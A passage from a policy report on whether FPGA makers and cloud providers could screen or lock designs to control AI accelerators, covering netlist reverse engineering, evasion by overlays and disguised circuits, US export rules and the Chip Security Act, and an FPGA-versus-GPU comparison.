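Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect search, because honest designers sometimes use the same structures as attackers. Engineers use ring oscillators in the random-number generators mentioned earlier, and also to identify individual chips, since tiny manufacturing differences make each oscillator run at a slightly different speed. Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty added the second stage of their detector so that a provider would not have to reject all these circuits.

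Their detector distinguishes a few harmless oscillators from a large bank that could overload the chip. A provider could similarly allow a limited number of loops, and Gnad and colleagues suggest setting the limit by experiment. But such a limit works only against attacks on the power supply. A single oscillator with a readable output can serve as a covert sensor, and a random-number generator also needs a readable output. A rule that accepts the generator may therefore accept the sensor too.

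Alrahis and colleagues chose the stricter policy of flagging even one oscillator, in line with AMD's and Amazon's rules. This policy is workable for Amazon because its customers have other ways to generate random numbers. A manufacturer that applied it to every FPGA it sold would block security products whose makers may have no alternative.

### Whether a maintained scanner can keep up

La and colleagues are optimistic about screening. They argue that an FPGA's limited number of component types limits the ways to build a harmful circuit, so a scanner kept up to date could cover them all. They see power and temperature monitoring as a second line of defence that works well once the scanner has removed the most dangerous designs.

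Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier argue in *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* that checking designs for known power-wasting structures will always be limited by attackers' ability to think of new ones. The history of the research supports them. Early attacks used simple ring oscillators, which are loops of logic, and providers banned such loops. Researchers then found oscillators that the rules did not recognise, followed by attacks that used memory conflicts, glitches and finally ordinary encryption circuits, and each new attack led to a new detector.

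In tests that Amazon permitted in 2020, La and colleagues found that harmful designs could also pass Amazon's checks. In *Silicon Heist* (2026), Klix, Hahn and colleagues reported that Amazon's F1 and F2 instances had lacked a restriction, a gap Amazon fixed before the paper was published.

Optimists about screening have the better case on loops and forbidden components. A chip's components are known in advance, and the manufacturer can work out which of them pass a signal on without a clock. The early failures also had more to do with the rules than with scanning itself, since AMD wrote its checks to catch designers' mistakes, not attacks. A provider could permit only the components and connections it had reviewed, which would block anything overlooked by default. This would cause more false alarms, but customers could ask for exceptions.

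But a list of components does not help much with ordinary circuits that become harmful in large numbers or with particular data. For these, the scanner has to estimate the risk, and Meta-Scanner's results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that it will miss some. Retraining takes only two minutes, but someone first has to discover the new attack and supply examples, and until then the provider depends on its monitoring.

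The findings about Amazon also show that a gap in a large company's checks can persist until outsiders look for it. Regular testing by independent researchers would help, and so would publishing the rules, although Panoff and colleagues would object that publishing them also helps attackers.

A provider has a good chance of noticing when a power attack gets past screening, because a machine crashes and somebody investigates. Covert sensors do not crash machines, and neither would an AI accelerator that stayed within the power limits. A regulator therefore could not rely on incidents to find gaps in its rules and would have to keep testing the scanner with its own accelerators.

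## Whether screening can tell what a circuit is for

Screeners today look for circuits that could damage a board or spy on their surroundings. To enforce a governance rule, they would have to determine whether a design is an AI accelerator that lacks the required controls. They would need to work out what the circuit computes, decide whether that counts as AI on a scale that matters, and check that any required control is present and that nothing bypasses it. Researchers in hardware reverse engineering have made good progress on the first of these tasks, mostly for other reasons, such as studying how thieves could copy a design.

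### How software recovers function from a netlist

*SoK* (2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides netlist analysis into four steps. The analyst splits the netlist into groups, identifies what each group does, recovers the algorithm the groups carry out together, and works out what the algorithm is for, a step the review calls sensemaking.

Splitting the netlist usually starts with the registers. A 16-bit number in the source code becomes 16 one-bit registers in the netlist, often with names that don't show they belong together. Software can regroup them because the bits of one number tend to share control signals, take their inputs from the same places and have similar logic in front of them.

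The software then traces backwards from each group of registers until it reaches other registers or the circuit's inputs. The logic in between, called a cone, determines the group's next value. A cone has no memory, so its output depends only on its current inputs, and software can probe it as a mathematical function.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, identify arithmetic in this way. Their tool assumes that a w-bit output has the form (c₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …) mod 2^w, where each t is an input, the square of an input or a product of two inputs. It then finds the constants by choosing what to feed in. Suppose a cone has three numbers, p, q and r, as inputs:

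- With all three at 0, the output is 0, so there is no constant term.
- Changing p alone or q alone leaves the output at 0, so neither contributes by itself.
- With only r set to 5, the output is 5, so the formula includes r.
- With p at 3, q at 5 and r at 0, the output is 15, so the formula includes p × q.

The cone therefore seems to compute p × q + r. If r comes from the register that stores the result, the circuit is a multiply-accumulate unit, the basic element of both AI accelerators and digital filters. The tool tests extreme values to determine how the circuit handles negative numbers and overflow, and then a separate checker tries to prove that the formula holds for every input.

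Graph neural networks learn from labelled examples instead of probing. Alrahis and colleagues built a detector for electrical attacks that classifies each design as a whole, but a network for function recovery labels each gate as part of an adder, a multiplier or some other block. It typically bases the label on the types of gate within two connections and the number of wires going in and out.

Language models can go further and write readable source code. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) had a separate AI agent rewrite each cone. A formal tool either proved that the new code matched the original gates or returned an input on which they differed, in which case the agent could try again. Other agents then combined the proven pieces.

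A cloud provider can skip some of this work because each of the chip's fixed arithmetic blocks appears as a named component in a design checkpoint. A simple search finds every multiplier that uses one. Function recovery still matters for multipliers built from lookup tables and for the logic that controls the arithmetic blocks.

### How accurate recovery is

The published results are strong on small circuits and weaker on unfamiliar ones. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of targets it finds.

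| Work | Task | Standard result | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GNN-RE* (2022) | Match gates to modules | 98.82% average accuracy | None reported |
| Cai and colleagues | Label arithmetic operations | 97.1% F1, using the *GNN-RE* method | 92.8% when the same operations are built differently |
| Cai and colleagues | Label whole blocks in an unfamiliar system | None | 84.5% F1 over all gates, 55.0% averaged over block types |
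| Tang and colleagues | Recover arithmetic without registers | All 30 contest circuits | None reported |
| Efe and colleagues | Recover compact source code | 17 of 21 pairings of model and design | 35 of 39 runs on disguised circuits |

The block-labelling test comes closest to what a screener would do. Cai and colleagues trained a network on variants of one small computer system, then tested whether it could find the processor, memory interface and other parts of a different one. The gap between 84.5% and 55.0% suggests that it labelled large blocks well and small ones badly. That would be suitable for finding a big accelerator, but not for finding the small licence check that a regulator wanted attached to the accelerator.

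Efe and colleagues counted a recovery as successful only if the code was provably equivalent to the netlist and removed more than 60% of its basic logic operators. When they gave a model the whole netlist at once, it succeeded on only six of the 21 pairings. The final version of their system recovered designs of up to 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an Intel 80386 processor in one of two runs, for about $25.

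At that price per gate, a design with a million gates would cost about $1,200 to analyse, and 500,000 such designs a day would cost about $600 million. A screener could avoid most of this expense. Accelerators consist of many copies of a few cells, so it could analyse one copy of each cell and match the rest. It could also reuse its results when a customer resubmitted a slightly altered design. Graph networks also handle larger circuits. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) reports that a graph network can identify control registers in netlists of millions of gates. A provider could use such a network to find the suspicious parts of a design and send only those to language models.

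Rearranging a circuit without changing its behaviour does little to hide its purpose from the best methods. Efe and colleagues tried misleading names, duplicated registers, different state codes and two other changes, and saw no clear fall in their success rate. Simpler methods were more fragile. On one audio interface, a small language model that read the whole netlist succeeded in all ten attempts, but in only one of ten after the team changed how the registers encoded their values.

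Adding a secret key worked much better. The team inserted gates that make a circuit behave correctly only when certain inputs carry the right 8 or 16 bits. In eight runs on these circuits, their system recovered the locked circuit every time but never the original design. A customer could likewise submit a locked accelerator and send the key after approval. Because cloud providers generate the bitstream, they could counter this by requiring the key with the submission and wiring its value permanently into the circuit.

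The step from algorithm to purpose is the least studied. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), Klix, Albartus and colleagues analysed a small FPGA in the iPhone 7. Its netlist had about 5,000 components, including four arithmetic blocks configured as multiply-accumulate units. The team spent months on this and had to record signals from a working phone to see what the circuit did. They turned the result into a short program and gave it to a signal-processing expert, who recognised a set of filters and a controller for the phone's vibration motor.

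With improved tools, the same team analysed a second signal-processing design in a few days, and an expert who had not been told what it was identified it correctly. Processors were harder because they send the same data through many different operations. *SoK* found only manual methods for working out what a circuit does, but a language model could now probably do much of the expert's work. Efe and colleagues tested a model on one small design. It correctly answered 44% of questions about the circuit's behaviour when given versions close to the raw netlist, and more than 80% when given compact code. Nobody has yet published a test of whether software can tell AI accelerators from other circuits when designers are trying to hide the accelerators.

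### A matrix array beside a radar and a video filter

Even a perfect account of what a circuit computes may not settle what it is for. Take an AI accelerator built around a 16-by-16 array of multiply-accumulate units. Each unit holds one weight, w, and the array computes 16 outputs from 16 inputs:

y_j = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_j16·x_16

This takes 256 multiplications. The accelerator handles a big layer of a neural network by working through it in 16-by-16 tiles.

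A radar beamformer can combine the signals from eight antennas into eight beams, each sensitive to a different direction. Radar engineers describe each signal with two numbers, p and q, and each weight with two more, u and v. Multiplying a signal by a weight gives up − vq and vp + uq, which takes four ordinary multiplications, so eight antennas and eight beams require 8 × 8 × 4 = 256. The beamformer takes in 16 numbers and outputs 16, so it also multiplies by a 16-by-16 matrix, and a classifier would be right to label it "matrix multiplication".

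A video filter can look just as similar. To sharpen or blur an image, it might multiply each pixel in a 16-by-16 window by a coefficient and add the 256 results. Image-recognition networks use the same operation, called convolution, with coefficients learned in training.

All three circuits have 256 multipliers, wide adders and regular wiring. Other features might distinguish them, but a determined designer could obscure each of those features.

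| Feature | AI array | Radar or video filter | How to blur it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | Often 8 bits or fewer, or 16-bit floating point | Often 12 to 16 bits for radar, 8 to 12 for video | Use wider numbers and waste some capacity |
| Weights | Change constantly | Stay fixed or change occasionally | Call the design an adaptive filter |
| Data source | Memory | A steady stream from antennas or a camera | Send the data through the host computer |
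| Other functions | Activation functions and normalisation | Fourier transforms, limits on signal size | Do these steps on the host computer |
| Scale | As many multipliers as will fit | As many as the signal requires | Split the work among several boards |

Memory traffic is probably the best clue to what a circuit is for. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so the array has to load 65,536 different tiles to process it once. A fixed filter loads its 256 coefficients at the start and keeps them. However, a netlist shows only that the weights can change, so a provider would have to watch the running design to learn how often they do.

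The purposes can also overlap. *Hardware-Aware Deployment of Joint SAR Compression and Despeckling on FPGA* (2026) describes a neural network that compresses and denoises radar images. A regulator would have to decide whether a radar containing such a network counts as an AI accelerator.

A rule could describe a circuit's structure rather than its purpose, for example "more than 2,000 multipliers whose weights can be reloaded from memory". Software could check that fairly reliably. But the rule would also cover large adaptive radars, whose makers would need exemptions.

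### Checking a design against reviewed source code

Screening is much easier if the customer also supplies the source code. A reviewer can read the code, with its modules and descriptive names, and software can then test whether the circuit does the same thing as the code (equivalence checking).

The checker pairs each register and output in one version with its counterpart in the other. For each pair, it looks for an input that gives them different values. For the voter circuit, one version is the expression (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c), and the other is the lookup table 00010111. They agree on all eight inputs, so the checker reports that they are equivalent. If someone had changed the table to 00010110, the checker would return the input 111 as proof of a difference.

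Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible combinations, too many to try one by one, so the checker uses logical reasoning to rule out large numbers of them at once. In Efe and colleagues' experiments, the two final proofs for a design together took a median of two seconds and a maximum of 251. Tang and colleagues note that circuits with many multipliers are difficult for conventional checkers, which is a drawback when checking accelerators. But if both versions use the chip's fixed arithmetic blocks, the checker can match the blocks to each other without proving how multiplication works.

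Design software can also change a circuit in ways that make it hard to match to its source. In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021) made a 32-bit counter that blinked a light. After the design software removed one unnecessary register, a commercial checker could no longer match even this simple circuit to its source. The checks worked when the team turned off some optimisations, processed the source with open-source tools first, or checked only one important block. These workarounds can make the circuit larger or slower. Cahill and colleagues also warn that checkers cannot handle modern designs with millions of gates.

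A check can also end without an answer. Tang and colleagues criticise an earlier tool for reporting success whenever it ran out of time without finding a difference. A provider would have to treat such cases as failures, or dishonest customers could pass the check by submitting circuits designed to make it run out of time.

Equivalence checking is still easier than inferring a circuit's purpose without a reference design, because it compares the circuit with one and doesn't require a definition of an AI accelerator. A provider could avoid the check by compiling the reviewed source code itself, just as Amazon already generates the bitstream. Customers would then have to reveal their source code as well as their netlist, and give up some control over how the software optimises their circuits. Someone would still have to judge what the source code was for.

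### When the program arrives after approval

An overlay is a programmable processor built out of FPGA logic. Users load its programs as data after the review, so the screener sees only the processor. The screener could read all of the design's source code and prove that the bitstream matched it, and still not know whether the chip would process radar signals or run a language model.

Overlays for neural networks are already ordinary products. One example is AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit. According to the radar-image paper, a user loads it onto the FPGA once and can then run any supported network by loading new weights from memory. *Reconfigurable Stream Network Architecture* (2024) says such overlays are attractive because users can compile a new neural-network operation in seconds, while a new bitstream can take hours or even days. Under a vendor lock, one signature on an overlay would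 cover every network its owner ran on it.

Overlays are slower than circuits built for one task, which is a strong objection when the overlay is a general-purpose processor. Suppose a simple processor core runs at 250 MHz and needs four clock cycles for each multiplication and addition. It would do 62.5 million of these operations a second, while the 16-by-16 array at the same clock speed would do 64 billion, about 1,000 times as many. *Bottom-Up FPGA Reconfigurable Accelerator Overlay Generation* (2026) cites research on FPGA systems with around a thousand cores, but on these assumptions, that many cores would only roughly match one small array.

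*Reconfigurable Stream Network Architecture* says that modern neural-network overlays rarely use general-purpose instructions, because they can't compete with a GPU unless their designers tailor the arithmetic to neural networks. A fast overlay therefore contains a large arithmetic array that a screener can find. The screener would not know which network the overlay ran, but could refuse the design or require built-in controls.

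The reply fails for overlays designed for other heavy arithmetic, such as the radar beamformer. Suppose the approved circuit lets its user load new weights and takes its input from memory. An evader could set every v to 0, so that the two results, up − vq and vp + uq, become up and uq. The circuit would then multiply two separate lists of eight numbers by the same 8-by-8 matrix, which is the operation a neural-network layer needs. Half of the 256 multiplications would be by zero, so the evader would lose only half the arithmetic speed and would not have to change the circuit.

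A real beamformer might lose more than that, because its designer would not have provided the memory bandwidth for constantly changing weights. Even so, an evader could accept losing much more than half the speed if the alternative was no accelerator at all.

A regulator could require each overlay to load only signed programs. This would recreate the vendor lock at the software level, and somebody would have to review programs as well as circuits. The requirement would suit an overlay that ran a few fixed programs in a product, but not one that researchers reprogrammed often.

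### Rules that do not depend on purpose

A provider could limit how much arithmetic any one customer gets, whatever it is for. The limit would have to cover multipliers built from lookup tables as well as the fixed arithmetic blocks. If an 8-bit multiplier took 80 tables, 500,000 tables would make 6,250 multipliers. Software could count them, since function recovery works best on small arithmetic circuits. A limit works against overlays too, because a program can't use multipliers that the chip doesn't have. But it would also restrict radar, video and scientific users who need as much arithmetic as an AI company does.

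Limits on links between boards would change little for customers of Amazon and Microsoft, whose rented FPGAs already lack direct network connections. Better methods of training over slow connections are also making such limits less effective, as they are for AI chips. A more selective rule would require permission only for designs that combine fast links with a great deal of arithmetic. This would spare a good share of honest users, since network switches need only the links and many video filters need only the arithmetic.

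Customers could also declare what each design is for, and the provider could audit a sample. An auditor could ask for source code, run an equivalence check and compare the declared use with the design's memory traffic. *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (2023) describes how to identify an accelerator on a cloud FPGA by measuring communication links. A provider is better placed to do this than an outsider because it controls the shell. Declarations also make evasion riskier, since a customer who falsely describes an accelerator as a radar filter can't claim to have misunderstood the rule.

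Auditing designs at random works poorly against overlays. If the provider thoroughly audits 2% of submissions, someone who submits 50 disguised accelerators has about a 64% chance of being caught at least once, while someone who submits one overlay and runs every network on it has a 2% chance. The provider should choose which designs to audit by hours of use, and inspect them while they are running.

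The provider could give AI users a legal route by offering a few approved accelerator designs that already contained a usage meter or licence check, and refusing other large arrays unless the customer got an exemption. Customers cannot edit the bitstream on Amazon's service, so they could not remove the control. The provider could also supply the approved block already placed and routed. Cahill and colleagues checked blocks of this kind by confirming that every configuration setting stayed the same, which is far simpler than proving that two different circuits behave alike. Companies that develop new accelerators would suffer most, because they rent FPGAs to test designs that nobody has approved yet.

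Customer identity checks require no analysis of the circuit, and they work equally well for fixed circuits and overlays. They would stop a buyer whom a regulator had already barred, if the provider also checked the people who load shared images. They would not reveal that a trusted customer had started running something else. A provider could use them to decide how closely to examine each design, giving small designs from known customers a quick scan and asking for source code when a new customer wanted to fill hundreds of FPGAs with multipliers.

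## Who could require these controls and which devices they would reach

No US law in force requires FPGAs to reject unapproved AI accelerator designs or cloud providers to look for them. The United States is best placed to impose such requirements because American companies make most of the world's FPGAs. Its government could attach conditions to export licences, require security features in exported chips, or give cloud providers new duties. In late 2026 it was working on all three, but its efforts were aimed at GPUs.

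### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls and sorts products into numbered categories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote category 3A090, which covers most AI chips. The category depends on total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations.

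A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the category. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 may also be, depending on its performance per square millimetre and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. A note to the category lists field-programmable logic devices among the chips it can include, so a fast enough FPGA counts.

Few FPGAs are powerful enough to reach the total processing performance (TPP) thresholds. AMD's Alveo V80, a data-centre card launched in 2024, has a large FPGA with 10,848 arithmetic blocks. Each block can do three 8-bit multiply-adds per clock tick, which count as six operations, so at 1 GHz the chip reaches about 65 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 65 by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of 520, a third of the lowest threshold. This figure is less certain than for a GPU because the owner can also build multipliers from the card's 2.6 million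 lookup tables. At 80 tables per multiplier and 500 MHz, these would add about 32 trillion operations per second and bring the TPP to nearly 780.

Some of AMD's Versal devices are much faster because they also contain AI engines, fixed processors for the arithmetic that neural networks use. In its February 2026 annual report, AMD said that the 2023 rules prevent it from shipping "certain" Versal FPGAs to China without a licence. These are probably models with AI engines. Since the engines are fixed silicon, AMD could build a licence check or usage meter into them, as CNAS and others propose for AI chips. That would leave only the programmable logic uncontrolled.

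An older, FPGA-specific category, 3A001.a.7, covers devices with more than 700 input and output pins, or with serial links that carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. The V80's four network ports carry a combined 800 gigabits per second. A large FPGA can therefore need an export licence for China because of its connections, even when its computing performance is well below the AI thresholds.

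BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants, and AMD warns investors that such conditions could be onerous. For example, BIS could license a shipment only if AMD had burned its own key digest into every device. This would require neither a new law nor new silicon. The government has already considered unusual terms. In August 2025, officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales of one AMD GPU to China, but by February 2026 they had published no rule requiring it.

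Conditions of this kind would reach only exports that need a licence. Buyers in the United States and most allied countries could still get unlocked devices, which could then reach the places where the locked ones were meant to go. AMD acknowledges that its screening and audits of distributors may not fully prevent diversion into restricted markets.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. It was not law as of 5 December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China.

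Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include it along with two other measures on China's access to chips. By October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

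Huizenga offered the most detailed recent version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the House defence bill in June. It covers chips in category 3A090, computers that contain them, related encryption items and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It excludes ordinary processors, network switch chips and any chip whose maker did not design or market it for data centres. A fast Versal device sold for servers would probably be covered. The V80 would not be covered unless the Commerce Department interpreted "substantially similar" broadly, and an FPGA sold for radars or cars would be exempt.

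Even for covered FPGAs, the bill would not lead directly to a vendor lock. It is meant to detect smuggling, and the Commerce Department could choose among on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed replies from chips to a server at a known location. Under a clause Huizenga included, nothing in the bill directs the department to require a location check that needs new hardware or a feature that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The bill would not apply to chips inside the United States.

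A firmware location check would suit some FPGAs better than others. On Versal, AMD could add it to the platform loader, which stays active while the device runs. An UltraScale+ FPGA without processor cores has no such program, so the check would have to be part of the customer's design, and the customer could leave it out. For those devices, only audits and statements would be practical. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be periodic, which gives a dishonest owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

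The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to impose the basic requirement. Within two years it would also have to study methods of preventing "unauthorized use", and it could require improved mechanisms up to two years after that. Those mechanisms might include a signature requirement for FPGAs, around 2030, if the department could show that the clause on hindering a chip's function did not prohibit it.

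Manufacturers will probably call any such requirement impractical, and regulators should test that claim. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking measures "potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could implement them, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. AMD would have more trouble arguing that signature checks on FPGAs are infeasible, because it already sells FPGAs with this feature.

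Congress could also define covered chips in a way that includes different FPGAs. Another June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) includes a bandwidth test, with thresholds of 1,400 gigabytes per second to memory, 1,100 to other chips, or 1,700 for the two combined. The V80's memory delivers only 820. But AMD advertises its Versal Premium line with up to 9 terabits per second of serial links, or 1,125 gigabytes per second. A device built for network equipment might therefore meet the test while a better AI accelerator did not.

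### Duties on companies that rent out chips

Rules on remote access have developed faster. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries abroad. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

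"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). An Nvidia B200, a data-centre GPU with a peak of about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 36,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 333 of them. The rule gives data centres that already supplied this much 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

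The rule covers the same categories as the Chip Security Act, so rented FPGAs count only if they are fast enough to fall under 3A090. The chip in Amazon's F2 has fewer and older arithmetic blocks than the V80 and is well below that threshold. Even if BIS counted such chips, reaching 12 million TPP would take about 23,000 cards as fast as the V80.

Data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, but they don't have to inspect what the customers run. The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop, which don't need a licence because BIS considers them less of a threat. A provider that relies on this exemption needs some evidence of what its customer is doing. An FPGA netlist would not be enough, because a recommender and a language model can run on the same overlay.

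The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse by their customers to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Under such a law, Amazon could report a suspicious design found in its existing checks, but it would have no duty to search for one.

Requiring cloud providers to search customers' designs would take a further rule. This would be the easiest of these measures to implement, because Amazon already receives every netlist and a few companies run nearly all the cloud FPGA services. BIS could add the requirement to the checks it demands of overseas data centres that want American chips. Export law is a weak basis for imposing it on data centres inside the United States, so Congress would probably have to act.

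### When regulators restricted router firmware

Regulators have tried before to control what owners load onto reconfigurable equipment. A Wi-Fi router's software sets the frequency and power of its radio, so an owner who replaces the software can make the router interfere with other users. In the United States, routers in the 5 GHz band disrupted weather radars near airports.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, adopted new rules for that band in March 2014. Manufacturers had to prevent third parties from reprogramming a device to transmit outside its approved frequencies, power and modulation. They could choose how, and the FCC named electronic signatures in software as one acceptable method. The rules applied to newly approved devices from June 2015 and to all devices on sale from June 2016.

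On paper, this left owners free to change everything except the radio settings. But in March 2015 guidance, the FCC asked manufacturers to explain how they protected devices from the installation of third-party firmware "such as DD-WRT", a popular free replacement for router software. Many users and engineers read this as a ban. About 260 of them, including internet pioneer Vint Cerf, sent the FCC a letter that October arguing that owners needed to be able to repair insecure routers themselves. In November the FCC removed the reference to DD-WRT and said it had not meant to prohibit open-source firmware.

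By then manufacturers were redesigning their products. TP-Link blocked replacement firmware on new routers for the US market and told customers the FCC's rules were the reason. Locking all the software was simpler than separating the radio settings from the rest. Linksys did separate them on its WRT routers, whose buyers valued open firmware. It worked with the chip maker Marvell to keep the radio limits in memory that replacement firmware could not change.

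In August 2016, the FCC settled a case against TP-Link for selling routers whose own menus let American users select another country's settings and transmit in the 2.4 GHz band above the permitted power. The violation had little to do with open-source software, but in addition to paying $200,000, TP-Link agreed to work with chip makers and open-source developers so that owners could install third-party firmware again. The original rules had never required this of anyone.

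The European Union has a broader rule in Article 3(3)(i) of its Radio Equipment Directive, adopted in 2014. It allows the European Commission to require that a device load only software whose compliance in combination with that device has been demonstrated. This is close to a legal requirement for a vendor lock. The rule applies only to types of equipment that the Commission names, and up to 2025 it had named none, after years of expert meetings, a public consultation and opposition from free-software groups. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers should not use such checks to keep out software from independent suppliers.

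If a regulator required FPGAs to refuse uncontrolled accelerators, some makers would probably follow TP-Link and lock every design to their own signature, because that is cheaper than working out which designs matter. The Linksys solution depended on the maker being able to isolate the regulated function in one place. The AI engines on a Versal chip are isolated this way, so AMD could control them and leave the programmable logic open, but it could not do the same for an accelerator built from ordinary logic.

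Owners would also lose more from a lock on FPGAs than from one on routers. A locked router still works as a router. An FPGA does nothing until a design is loaded onto it, so it would be useless to an owner whose designs the manufacturer won't sign.

### Makers and devices within reach

Three American companies, AMD, Altera and Lattice, sell most of the world's FPGAs. The latest comparable figures for all three are from 2024, because Intel sold 51% of Altera to the investment firm Silver Lake in September 2025. In 2024, AMD's embedded segment, mainly the former Xilinx business, took in about $3.6 billion, or 64% of the three companies' total. Altera took in about $1.5 billion (27%) and Lattice about $0.5 billion (9%). AMD's true share is somewhat lower, because its embedded segment also sells ordinary processors and the total leaves out Microchip, the fourth large maker, which is also American.

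The market for large devices is even more concentrated. Lattice and Microchip sell mostly small and medium FPGAs, so a rule that bound AMD and Altera would cover nearly all new devices outside China that could do serious AI work. Achronix, a smaller maker of fast FPGAs, is also American.

The lock might depend on people outside US control. A manufacturer would burn its key digest into fuses during testing or packaging, and AMD buys most of its packaging and test services from joint ventures with affiliates of Tongfu, a Chinese company. AMD may have its FPGAs packaged elsewhere, but if the joint ventures package them, a worker could leave the fuses blank on some devices, and AMD would need to check the devices again before sale.

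The main suppliers beyond American reach are Chinese makers, including Gowin, Anlogic, Pango and Fudan Microelectronics. They are still small; Anlogic, for example, took in roughly $90 million in 2024, less than 2% of the three American companies' total. Their larger devices are comparable to AMD's Virtex-7, a 28-nanometre generation that Xilinx introduced in 2010. A Virtex-7 with 3,600 arithmetic blocks reaches about 5 trillion operations per second at top speed, so matching a V80 would take about 13 of them. Customers who want unlocked devices would give these makers a reason to improve. AMD already tells investors that US export controls help Chinese competitors develop and sell their own products.

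The United States can slow Chinese FPGA designers through the foundries they use. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip (roughly, one made at 16 nanometres or below) is a data-centre AI chip in category 3A090 unless the designer is on an approved list or can overcome the presumption in other ways. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule removes some of those other ways for designers in China and certain other countries. A Chinese company that ordered a large modern FPGA from a foundry in Taiwan would face this presumption even if the chip were intended for base stations. It could avoid the presumption by using a Chinese foundry.

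The number of FPGAs in clouds is harder to establish because neither the makers nor the cloud providers publish it. Xilinx's accounts suggest a rough upper limit, since data centres brought in about a tenth of its revenue in its last full year as an independent company, which ended in spring 2021. That tenth included cards that companies bought for their own servers and chips that cloud providers used internally, as Microsoft did for Brainwave. Rented FPGAs must therefore be well under a tenth of sales by value, and a smaller share by number because they are among the most expensive models. Microsoft's withdrawal from FPGA rental in May 2027 will reduce the share further.

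A screening duty on cloud providers would thus miss more than nine in ten FPGAs. It would be more effective against someone who needs many large FPGAs at short notice and cannot afford to buy them, since Amazon is an obvious place to rent them. A lock would cover FPGAs outside the cloud, but only new ones.

### One AI accelerator against one FPGA

Whether the missing nine-tenths matter depends on how much AI work the devices can do. The B200 and the V80 can be compared fairly because both went on sale recently and have their own fast memory and an 8-bit integer mode. Nvidia publishes no price for the B200, but in 2024 its chief executive put the price of chips in that generation at $30,000 to $40,000. The V80's list price at launch was $9,495.

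| | Nvidia B200 | AMD Alveo V80 | B200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 4,500 trillion | 65 trillion | 69 times |
| The same, per dollar | 129 billion | 6.9 billion | 19 times |
| The same, per watt | 4.5 trillion (at 1,000 W) | 0.34 trillion (at 190 W) | 13 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 0.82 terabytes per second | 10 times |
| The same, per dollar | 229 megabytes per second | 86 megabytes per second | 2.6 times |

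One B200 can do as much arithmetic as 69 V80 cards. Those cards would cost about $655,000 and draw 13 kilowatts. Newer accelerators widen the gap. Nvidia rates Rubin, its 2026 generation, at about five times the B200's speed for 4-bit numbers.

Neither chip reaches these peak figures in practice, and the FPGA probably falls further short. Large designs often run at 300 to 500 MHz instead of the 1 GHz assumed here, which would double or triple the ratio. The comparison also ignores the months of engineering that an accelerator design can take, although AI coding agents have made that work much cheaper. Prices may have changed, since AMD reported an industry-wide memory shortage in early 2026.

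The ratio also hides a large difference between training a model and running one. Training keeps the arithmetic units busy and requires fast links between chips. The B200's links carry 1.8 terabytes per second, against 0.2 for the V80's network ports, counting both directions. But a language model answering a single user spends most of its time reading its weights from memory, once for each word or part of a word it produces. A model with 20 gigabytes of weights fits in the V80's 32 gigabytes of memory, and at 0.82 terabytes per second the card could read the weights 41 times a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. For this kind of work, the FPGA delivers more than a third as much performance per dollar as the GPU.

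### Whether the gap justifies a universal lock

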